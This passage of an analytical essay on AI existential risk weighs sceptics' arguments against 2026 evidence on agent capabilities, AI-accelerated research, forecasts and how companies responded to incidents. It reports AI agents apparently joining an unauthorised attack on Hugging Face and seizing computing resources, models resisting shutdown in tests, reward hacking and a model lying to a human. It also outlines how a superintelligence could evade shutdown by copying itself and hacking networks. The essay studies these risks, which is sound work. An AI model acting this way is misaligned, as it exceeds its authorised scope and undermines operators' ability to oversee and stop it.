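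Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, shows when this is right. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that dangerous AI is near, and then learns about the recent advances.

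| How much likelier the advances were if danger is near | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely either way | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 1.5 to 9 | about 14% |
| 5 times as likely | 5 to 9 | about 36% |

The sceptic is right in the first row. The advances had a 1% chance of happening whether or not danger is near, so even if they are astonishing, she has no reason to move from 10%.

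So the sceptic needs to show that these advances would have been just as likely if dangerous AI were still far away. The age of the argument doesn't show that. It is plausible for a chatbot that writes better poems, but less so for agents that break into another company's computers without anyone telling them to. We would expect to see something like this first if dangerous agents were a few years off, but we might not have seen it yet if they were fifty years off. Newport would presumably answer that careless companies could produce such incidents with limited technology. Nobody can measure how many times more likely these incidents are if dangerous AI is near than if it is far away, and reasonable people could put the ratio at 1.2 or at 5.

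It also helps to separate when capable agents will arrive from what they will do. If only very capable agents could cause the disaster, then

chance of disaster by 2036 = chance of such agents by 2036 × chance that they cause a disaster by then if they exist.

The old argument is about what such agents would do, while progress mostly bears on when they will arrive. Even an old, abstract argument can become much more pressing if their arrival becomes more likely. With invented figures, a 20% chance that they arrive and a 30% chance of disaster if they do give a 6% risk of disaster. If recent advances raise the chance of arrival to 60%, the risk rises to 18%, although nobody has learned anything new about whether capable agents are dangerous.

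Progress can also lower the risk. If language models turned out to be easier to align than people had feared, and this halved the chance of disaster from 30% to 15%, the total risk would be 9% instead of 18%. That would still be higher than the original 6%, but a larger improvement in alignment could bring it below that.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, objects to putting numbers on the risk from AI. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she points to two studies. In one, nine expert forecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. In the other, which involved 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts, the estimated probability of AI causing human extinction by the end of the century was 0.38%. The questions and dates differ, but not by enough to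 explain the gap. Véliz concludes that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless".

This is a good reason to distrust the 10% in the example, but a weaker reason to think that nothing has changed, because people can judge whether evidence raises or lowers the risk without knowing what estimate to start from. Evidence that is five times as likely if danger is near as if it is not would move one person's estimate from 0.38% to about 1.9%, and another's from 30.5% to about 69%. They would still disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, but both should be more worried than before.

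Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, makes a related objection in the Los Angeles Times piece *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). He says that forecasts of extinction from AI are better understood as prophecies, because they all rely on "critical untestable assumptions" about how events would lead there. If an assumption really can't be tested, no evidence can make it more or less probable. That may be true of the last step, from an AI out of control to the death of everyone. But researchers have already tested earlier steps, such as whether models resist being shut down or act against people who get in their way.

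### Are language models the wrong kind of machine?

Instrumental convergence applies to agents with goals. According to Brookings, AI models are tools without goals of their own, and even superintelligent ones would do nothing unless people told them to. If so, better language models might be as harmless as better encyclopedias. A model that only predicts text will complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" even if someone is about to switch it off, because it has no goals that depend on what happens next.

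Yet Brookings also describes an agent that developers trained to collect points in a computer race, hoping it would learn to win. Instead, it learned to go round in circles collecting points. Nobody would say the agent had purposes of its own in any deep sense, but it was pursuing something its developers didn't want. Brookings accepts that a superintelligence with a badly specified task could be extremely dangerous for the same reason. The danger therefore depends little on whether a goal is really the machine's own.

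Developers now also train language models as agents that complete long tasks. An agent that gives up halfway usually earns no reward, so training favours whatever keeps the agent working when it meets an obstacle. Such an agent has a goal in the only sense the argument requires. The goal may disappear when the task ends, which limits the danger, though less so as tasks get longer.

One of the main advances since 2023 is the move from chatbots to agents, which pursue goals. If people felt safe then because chatbots had no goals, then by the same reasoning the risk has gone up.

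Newport argues more convincingly that millions of software developers use agents based on language models "with minimal issues". The trouble came when OpenAI, wanting to do well on a hacking test, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released large numbers of agents into a poorly secured environment. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping that one will avoid crashing for long enough to win a navigation contest. Newport is right that ordinary agents are mostly harmless. But if a company can make them dangerous by adding some tools and removing some restrictions, they can't be dismissed as the wrong kind of machine to pose a threat.

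Models might also pick up goals from us. In Nonzero's *OK, it's time to freak out about AI*, written just after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the journalist Robert Wright writes that he used to dismiss takeover scenarios for much the same reason as LeCun and Zador. He reasoned that evolution gave people their desire for power, but an AI would have whatever motives its designers chose, and they wouldn't be foolish enough to create it in our image. Then he realised that language models are trained to imitate human writing, which reflects "our patterns of thought and belief and desire", including the desire for power.

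When Wright asked ChatGPT whether it wanted more influence, it said it had no desires. This didn't reassure him, because developers had trained it to talk that way. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, had recently declared its love for a New York Times writer and tried to get him to leave his wife. Wright thought a model whose guardrails failed like this could also profess a love of power.

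He admitted that saying such things isn't the same as doing them, and that nobody was likely to put a chatbot in charge of nuclear weapons. He was also alarmed that GPT-4 had lied to a human worker, but the lie served a task researchers had given it, so it is little evidence of a desire for power. Later work on emergent misalignment supports him better. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on bad advice, it began to write like a nasty character, presumably one it had learned from human text.

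But human writing is also full of kindness, loyalty and people who give up power, so a machine that absorbs human motives could be safer than one without them. Wright's argument does still undermine the assumption that a machine which didn't evolve can't want what evolved creatures want.

### Is it reassuring that models grasp human values?

Some people think language models have made the danger smaller. An old worry was that nobody could describe what people want to a machine in enough detail. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, recalls an essay by Yudkowsky in which you wish for your mother to be out of a building but forget to say that you want her unharmed, and a genie throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares gave the example of the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which follows Mickey Mouse's instructions for filling a cauldron and floods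 the room. He called this "pretty realistic" by the standards of fictional AI.

GPT-4 doesn't usually make this sort of mistake. Barnett argues that it can distinguish good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and that it will give its judgement when asked. In the computing centre example, the engineers made a rule about hospitals but forgot the town's water pumps. If they asked a model like GPT-4 whether each plan was acceptable, it would very likely reject any that harmed the hospitals or the pumps, so the engineers would no longer have to think of everything in advance.

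The order in which AI has gained its abilities is also encouraging. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised another commenter's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". His colleague Rob Bensinger later acknowledged that neither of them had expected AI to be so good at language so early, before it could match people at science in general. If machines had learned to understand us only when they became dangerous, we would have had little time to make use of that understanding.

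The usual reply is that a machine can understand a value without caring about it. Soares has said that a machine could of course work out what people value by reading about them, and that the hard part is making it care. Barnett claims that Yudkowsky's group had described two hard problems, specifying what people want and getting a machine to pursue it, and that the first now looks much easier. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about what people want.

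How reassuring this is depends on how hard each problem was. If both must be solved and each has an independent 50% chance of being solved, the chance of success is 25%, and solving one raises it to 50%. But if specifying human values always had a 95% chance of success and getting a machine to care about them had a 30% chance, solving the easier problem raises the total only from 28.5% to 30%. Much of the argument between Barnett and his critics is about which of these cases is closer to what the critics used to believe.

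A model that judges well in conversation may also be a poor judge of a more capable agent. If it wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand and its errors are independent, then

chance that at least one harmful plan gets through = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

where n is the number of harmful plans that the agent tries. For 10 plans the chance is about 1%, but for 1,000 it is about 63%. An agent that searches more widely will find more of the judge's mistakes, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training can make this worse by rewarding whatever the judge approves. The judge therefore has to improve along with the agent.

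A year later, Barnett put his point more simply. People used to imagine an AI that would follow a slightly wrong instruction to its logical extreme, but language models usually do what the user means. This describes most chatbot conversations well, but not the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents apparently understood that the attack was out of bounds but gave the limit too little weight. Other agents refused to join, which suggests that understanding a limit does sometimes affect what an agent does.

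In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) makes the broader argument that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value our existence. This contradicts the orthogonality thesis, and the evidence about GPT-4 doesn't support his claim over the thesis, because a model's knowledge of what people value is compatible with either view. He adds that if one AI did threaten us, people could fight back with similarly powerful AIs on our side, which might work, but only if someone had managed to align them.

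Hanson thinks it may not matter much whether machines care about us. He says economists believe people rarely break the law or seize each other's property by force mainly because they fear legal punishment and social disapproval, not because they are altruistic. Anyone who starts a violent grab also has to fear becoming a target of the next one. He thinks the same incentives would restrain AIs. Barnett similarly expects unaligned AIs to seek legal rights and trade with us instead of overthrowing our institutions.

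This argument holds even if machines are entirely selfish, but only while somebody can catch and punish offenders. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems legal rights depends on the same condition, and recent AI advances make it harder to meet.

### Would people do the same harm first?

Lazar and colleagues argue that whatever harm a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely to do it, and much earlier. One reason to expect this is that a criminal who wants to attack a power grid needs an AI that is good at hacking, while an AI acting against everyone's wishes would also need some reason to attack and a way to avoid being stopped. Lazar and colleagues are concerned about powerful people as well as criminals, because they think history suggests that the greatest risks come from those who use a technology to accumulate power and wealth. Franzen is also more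 worried about people who use AI to oppress and kill each other.

Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm. Many people want to commit fraud or blackmail, but hardly anyone wants to kill everybody, and those who do would find it difficult. Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate) as ways in which AI might cause extinction. According to the Los Angeles Times, they said that extinction "cannot be ruled out", but that all three would need human action and that anyone who attempted it would have to overcome significant constraints. An indifferent machine would not need to want anyone dead to cause extinction. Misuse is therefore likely to come first for most crimes, but this is less clear for extinction.

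Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a broader version, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. Frailty here includes ignorance, bias and forgetfulness as well as recklessness and malice, and organisations can suffer from it as much as individuals. In simplified form:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If that is so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the frailties involved.
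3. So people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. They already have other good reasons to reduce these frailties.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

It follows that there is little need to spend much on those scenarios.

The last step of the argument is doubtful because people can both reduce frailties and study takeover scenarios. Reducing the right frailties may even require studying those scenarios. Knowing that they were forgetful doesn't tell the engineers at the computing centre what else they have forgotten. To find out, they would have to work through how an agent could get more power, which is the kind of study the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

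Swoboda and colleagues also question the first step. Even if several research groups each behave responsibly, others might produce something dangerous by combining their results. A defender could say that combining them without enough care is a human frailty too. But if every accident with a technology counts as human frailty, the argument amounts only to the claim that people can prevent disasters by not making the mistakes that cause them, which is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to work on.

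The attack on Hugging Face shows how this happens. The Los Angeles Times commentary blames the agents' human handlers, who had "taken their eyes off the ball", and Newport calls OpenAI negligent. Lazar and colleagues count negligent and reckless people as rogue humans, along with malicious ones, so they could describe OpenAI as the rogue human here. That may be right, but OpenAI still has to do alignment research to find out why about 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered.

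People normally learn to handle a technology by making mistakes with it, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that we might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence. They also doubt that we can overcome our frailties well enough. Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one camp of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks from AI would shrink if people behaved more wisely, but they don't think this makes research on takeover unnecessary.

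Some safeguards, such as repairing weaknesses in a company's software, protect against both criminals and stray agents. Others only work against people. An AI company can train its models to refuse dangerous requests, and it can close the accounts of customers who keep making them. Neither measure applied in July 2026, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face.

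## How near is such a machine, and would warning come in time?

In 2023, Lazar and colleagues assumed that runaway AI depended on a scientific advance nobody could foresee. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, mostly because developers pushed known methods further. Developers still start with language models that predict text, but now train them with much more reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics.

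Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that this approach had brought striking gains that year, largely without bigger training runs. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% within the year. They took this as a sign that developers would find more such techniques.

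Superintelligence may need something that language models lack, as Newport believes, but it has become harder to say what. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, points out that until about a decade ago anyone could name easy tasks that AI couldn't do, such as identifying an object in a picture. Today any list of AI's limits soon becomes outdated. This removes one reason for being confident that a dangerous machine is far away, though it doesn't show that one is near.

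### How long a task can an AI agent finish?

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that METR expects an agent to complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though it might spend only ten minutes on each.

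*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates for most of the models below. The o3 figure comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which took it from press coverage of METR's November update.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
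|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

Going from 4 minutes to 40 hours is a 600-fold increase, or slightly more than nine doublings in three and a half years. In its original paper, METR found a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024. Faisal now puts the figure at about 3.6 months. A working year of 2,000 hours is between five and six doublings away from a working week. Agents would reach it in the spring of 2028 at the faster rate and around the end of 2029 at the slower one, though neither rate is guaranteed to hold.

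METR acknowledges weaknesses in this measure. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that all the original tasks involved software engineering or research, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that those that drove the estimate mostly took people eight hours or less. When METR switched to new tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, though *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new values generally lay within the old margins of error. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could hardly tell where its limit was. The 12-hour estimate has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes David Rein of METR as insisting that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

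The horizon also depends heavily on the reliability required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Reliability also affects how much warning people would get, because an agent that wanted to escape its operators' control would probably have to do several difficult things in a row without a visible mistake. If it has an 80% chance of success at each of ten steps, it completes all ten about 11% of the time, so people would see many failed attempts for each success. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time, and people would have few failures to learn from.

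In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The exponential trend continued, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

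Mathematics is at the other extreme, since a computer can check a formal proof line by line. In late November, the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the field's most famous open problems. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the formal proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A system that can do this but can't design a useful test for another AI has uneven abilities, so we shouldn't expect a single number to describe them.

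Agents also do worse at real work than in METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

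The tasks that agents complete half the time are therefore less than a tenth as long at OpenAI as in METR's tests. If the ratio stayed at ten, real work would lag the tests by about a year, because ten is a little more than three doublings. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. He finds that the length of the tasks agents complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would imply. OpenAI's staff may have given their agents harder jobs as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Still, his comparison gives good reason to doubt that an agent that can complete tasks a working week long in METR's tests could work unsupervised in an office for a week.

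### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that design better machines, and AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own development work AI does. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

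None of this shows how much research has accelerated. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company said in its August risk report it did not believe its models had reached this point, and that it invited METR to check.

An 11-week METR study published on 5 November found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the reason. Its best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI. People at Anthropic still directed the research and used the models mainly as assistants.

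Allowing for its uncertainties, METR thought the real factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of METR's reasons. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He defends the redactions by saying the details would help other companies go faster.

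Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, but the number is less inconsistent with a doubling than it looks. If half of a research project consists of work that agents do 12 times faster and the other half consists of waiting for experiments, the whole project goes

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8 times as fast.

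Even infinitely fast agents could only double its speed, unless they also reduced the number of experiments.

OpenAI's figures show no doubling. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site, puts OpenAI's progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year on a version of an index by Epoch AI, a research institute. Epoch estimates 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024, so OpenAI's pace is only about 17% faster. OpenAI and Anthropic use different indices and periods, and Anthropic's number includes unreleased models, so both companies' figures could be correct. OpenAI's researchers also said that the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra had come mostly from people. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, did find an acceleration, but mainly in programming and mathematics.

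AI agents have a mixed record at improving AI without help. METR gave six models a public challenge in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% of speed gained, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. With up to $10,000 to spend per run, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models gained nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic both had better models by November, so this result may be out of date.

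Faster progress would become an intelligence explosion only if each improvement brought the next one sooner, even as the remaining problems got harder. Suppose one generation of models takes six months to develop and each later one takes r times as long as the one before.

- If r is 1, progress continues at a steady pace.
- If r is 1.1, it slows down.
- If r is 0.8, no number of generations would take more than 6 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 30 months in total.

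No real process could keep r at 0.8 forever, but it wouldn't need to for long. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it said it was not confident about this. As Rodriguez points out, a faster cycle also leaves less time to check that each model is safe before it helps build the next. With r at 0.8, developers would have six months for the first generation and about two and a half months for the fifth.

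Longer time horizons and faster research cycles are measures of ability. They don't show that a system gives people too little weight, and a very capable system could still do what its operators intend. The evidence about goals comes from shutdown tests and the July incidents, and the behavior seen there need not get worse as models improve. Ability may still matter indirectly, because if a system has a reason to avoid shutdown so that it can finish a task, that reason lasts as long as the task, and more capable systems can take on longer tasks.

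### When do forecasters expect it?

The AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in that year. The group has since revised its forecast twice. Its December 2025 model predicted an automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. 一色 had found the original 2027 date close to fortune-telling.

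Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, then moved the forecast date for this milestone earlier again, mainly because METR's time horizons were rising faster than they had expected. In their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier and conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

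Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their view much more in response to METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

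Lifland and colleagues worked this out partly by running their existing model many times and keeping only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The factor comes from METR's numbers, since 80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7. But even the most aggressive version of the model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. With a mismatch this large, either the model or the measurement may be wrong, and in both cases the few runs that match are an unreliable guide. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. They also made several simpler extrapolations that point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, although these draw on much of the same data.

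Larger panels give later dates. In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that a "weakly general" AI would arrive in August 2028. Such an AI has to pass a few set tests, such as an exam and an old video game. For the site's full version, which must also be able to assemble a model car with a robot, the median was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. In its June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave 2050 for an AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it arrives this century.

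| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Median or most likely date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures model | December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
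| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals | 2050 |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions, since a machine can automate research long before it can build a model car, and partly because the forecasters disagree. The two larger panels also answered before METR's report on Anthropic, and the Forecasting Research Institute has said that its median expert seems to be underestimating progress substantially. But a group whose date has gone from 2027 to 2031 and back within about a year and a half may well move it again. The forecasts are all about ability, so even a correct one would not give the date of a disaster.

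### The checkpoints argument

Someone can believe such a machine will arrive soon and still expect plenty of warning. In their Noema essay, Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could cause extinction only after several large, visible changes, which they call checkpoints, and that people could intervene at each one.

They derive the checkpoints from how one species has driven others extinct in the past, by competing with them for resources, hunting them, or altering their environment. An AI could compete with us only in a fully automated economy, and could hunt us only if somebody gave it control of weapons of mass destruction. It could wreck the climate only through data centres and power plants, which for now people have to build. They think the best defence against an AI that tried to talk people into doing these things for it would be the work already under way against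 online scams and manipulation.

Because of these checkpoints, Richards and colleagues expect us to know in advance when the danger is becoming credible. They compare the danger to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but is so unlikely that we spend little on it.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. A superintelligence that threatened humanity would first have to pass several checkpoints.
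2. These include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the entire economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and losing the ability to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. So people can prevent the threat by making good decisions at these points.

The psychologist Steven Pinker said that the way to deal with a malevolent and tamperproof doomsday computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He later came to see AI as an existential risk, though mainly because people could misuse it.

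Most of the checkpoints come after somebody has built a superintelligence, and Swoboda and colleagues don't think those would work. Such a machine could earn money on financial markets, win people over with persuasive messages, and break into military networks. It could also copy itself onto many computers and make itself so essential to power grids and banks that switching it off would do serious damage.

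They think the chance to stop before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to. Models have gained abilities that their developers didn't predict, and tools for looking inside them can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Companies that profit from progress also have a motive to play down the danger. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause, but no leading company paused.

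Their objection to the later checkpoints assumes a machine that has all of these skills from the start. If AI improves gradually, as LeCun and Hanson expect, weaker systems will try some of these things first and fail, and people will learn from those failures. Richards and colleagues also have a point about the physical world, since a machine that hacked into a bank would still have no chip factory. But their checkpoints, like their argument from mutual dependence, are mostly about extinction, not loss of control.

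A long series of checkpoints can also look safer than it is. Suppose there are five, and people have a 30% chance of missing each one. If the failures are independent, the chance of missing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But if there is also a 10% chance of something that would make people miss every checkpoint at once, such as a race in which nobody dares to stop, the total rises to slightly over 10%, and adding a sixth checkpoint would hardly change it.

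### Where the checkpoints stand in late 2026

Developers are openly trying to build a superintelligence, and the Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Signs of how close they are can be hard to see from outside the companies, which have the strongest interest in succeeding. METR based its estimate partly on three Anthropic models that the public has never used, whose training finished between July and October. In Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford says the acceleration becomes visible only when these internal models are included.

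People still control the physical resources, so a strike or an export ban could stop the supply. Computing power is a partial exception, because an agent can take over machines that people have already built. Russell says this happened at OpenAI in July.

The Noema essay is still right that a fully automated economy is far off. AI agents write most of Anthropic's code, but they can't repair a power line.

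No government is known to have handed an AI system control over nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep that control. Zvi notes that the United States now also has some protection against biological weapons through a national policy on nucleic acid screening, meant to catch orders for dangerous genetic material. However, the attack on Hugging Face supports Swoboda and colleagues' claim that an AI may get into systems nobody gave it access to.

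In 2026, operators could still shut down every agent they knew was misbehaving, but AISI and OpenAI each took several days to notice the misbehavior.

### Did the warnings of 2026 bring action?

The checkpoints argument depends on people both noticing warnings and acting on them. The year 2026 is a fair test of whether they act, since they had several clear warnings, but it is an easy test because acting on them required fairly little sacrifice.

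The companies responded by pausing some of their work. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI said it would stop its most capable models from using tools in training and testing until it had better safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. No law required OpenAI to make this costly decision.

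The incidents also changed what people worked on. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment grew by 77% from January to September, and that it grew faster after the attack on Hugging Face.

But the pauses were short, and the companies decided for themselves when to end them. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company may have fixed the problem with the previous model or become more willing to accept it, and the release alone doesn't show which. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. Anthropic finished training another unreleased model in September or October, around the time Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down. He had asked for companies to slow down together, so this isn't exactly hypocrisy, but they had not done so.

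Anthropic's own threshold may be the best test, because the company chose it in advance. Rodriguez says that by the time AI doubled the pace of its research, Anthropic planned to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development. METR's central estimate is that AI has almost exactly doubled the pace, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as reading the report to mean that the company has already crossed the threshold. McCandlish says it is hard to know exactly how much AI speeds up the work, and he has promised an analysis of where Anthropic stands. Both positions are defensible given the range. But if people can argue for months about whether the threshold has been crossed, it gives them less warning than its designers intended.

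Governments did less. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, with no legal force, on internal controls and outside auditors. According to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, Trump has also limited regulation by the states and chosen a partnership in which developers let intelligence agencies examine new models before release. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it.

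Trump's main reason is competition with China, and many people think a race leaves no choice. If one country builds powerful AI first, it might dominate the other, which puts the two in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give the payoffs as 3 each if neither side races, 2 each if both do, and 4 for a side that races alone while the other gets nothing. They reply that these numbers leave out the danger racing creates for the winner, including war and loss of control. If that danger lowers the winner's payoff by two points, racing alone is worth only 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. They concede that a side certain its rival would race might still want to race too, so it matters a great deal whether each can check what the other is doing.

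This is one reason measurement has become a political question. OpenAI has proposed that companies publish how well their models predict text as training methods improve, and has suggested that this figure could help set the pace of development. Outsiders would then have something to check before a model is released. A year earlier, Bengio and his co-authors found that an annual report was already too slow to keep up.

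### How much warning is enough?

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough to prepare an adequate safeguard. If Lifland and colleagues are right, METR's November report came roughly a year before the machines it warns about. That would be long enough to improve a company's security but probably not to develop a new alignment method.

A simple model shows what is at stake when nobody knows the date. Say that the chance of a dangerous system arriving is constant over time, at a rate of h a year, and that an adequate safeguard takes eight years to prepare. If work starts after a delay of d years, then

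chance that the system arrives before the safeguard = 1 − e^(−h × (8 + d))

where e is about 2.718. The rates below are invented.

| Yearly rate of arrival | Work starts now | Work starts in five years | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 23% | 8 points |
| 10% | 55% | 73% | 18 points |
| 50% | 98% | over 99% | under 2 points |

Even if the system has only a 2% chance of arriving each year, and so would take 50 years on average, waiting five years to start work adds eight percentage points to the risk of being unprepared. Someone who thinks the danger is probably decades away can therefore still have good reason to start now. Hanson's argument for waiting is weakest in such cases.

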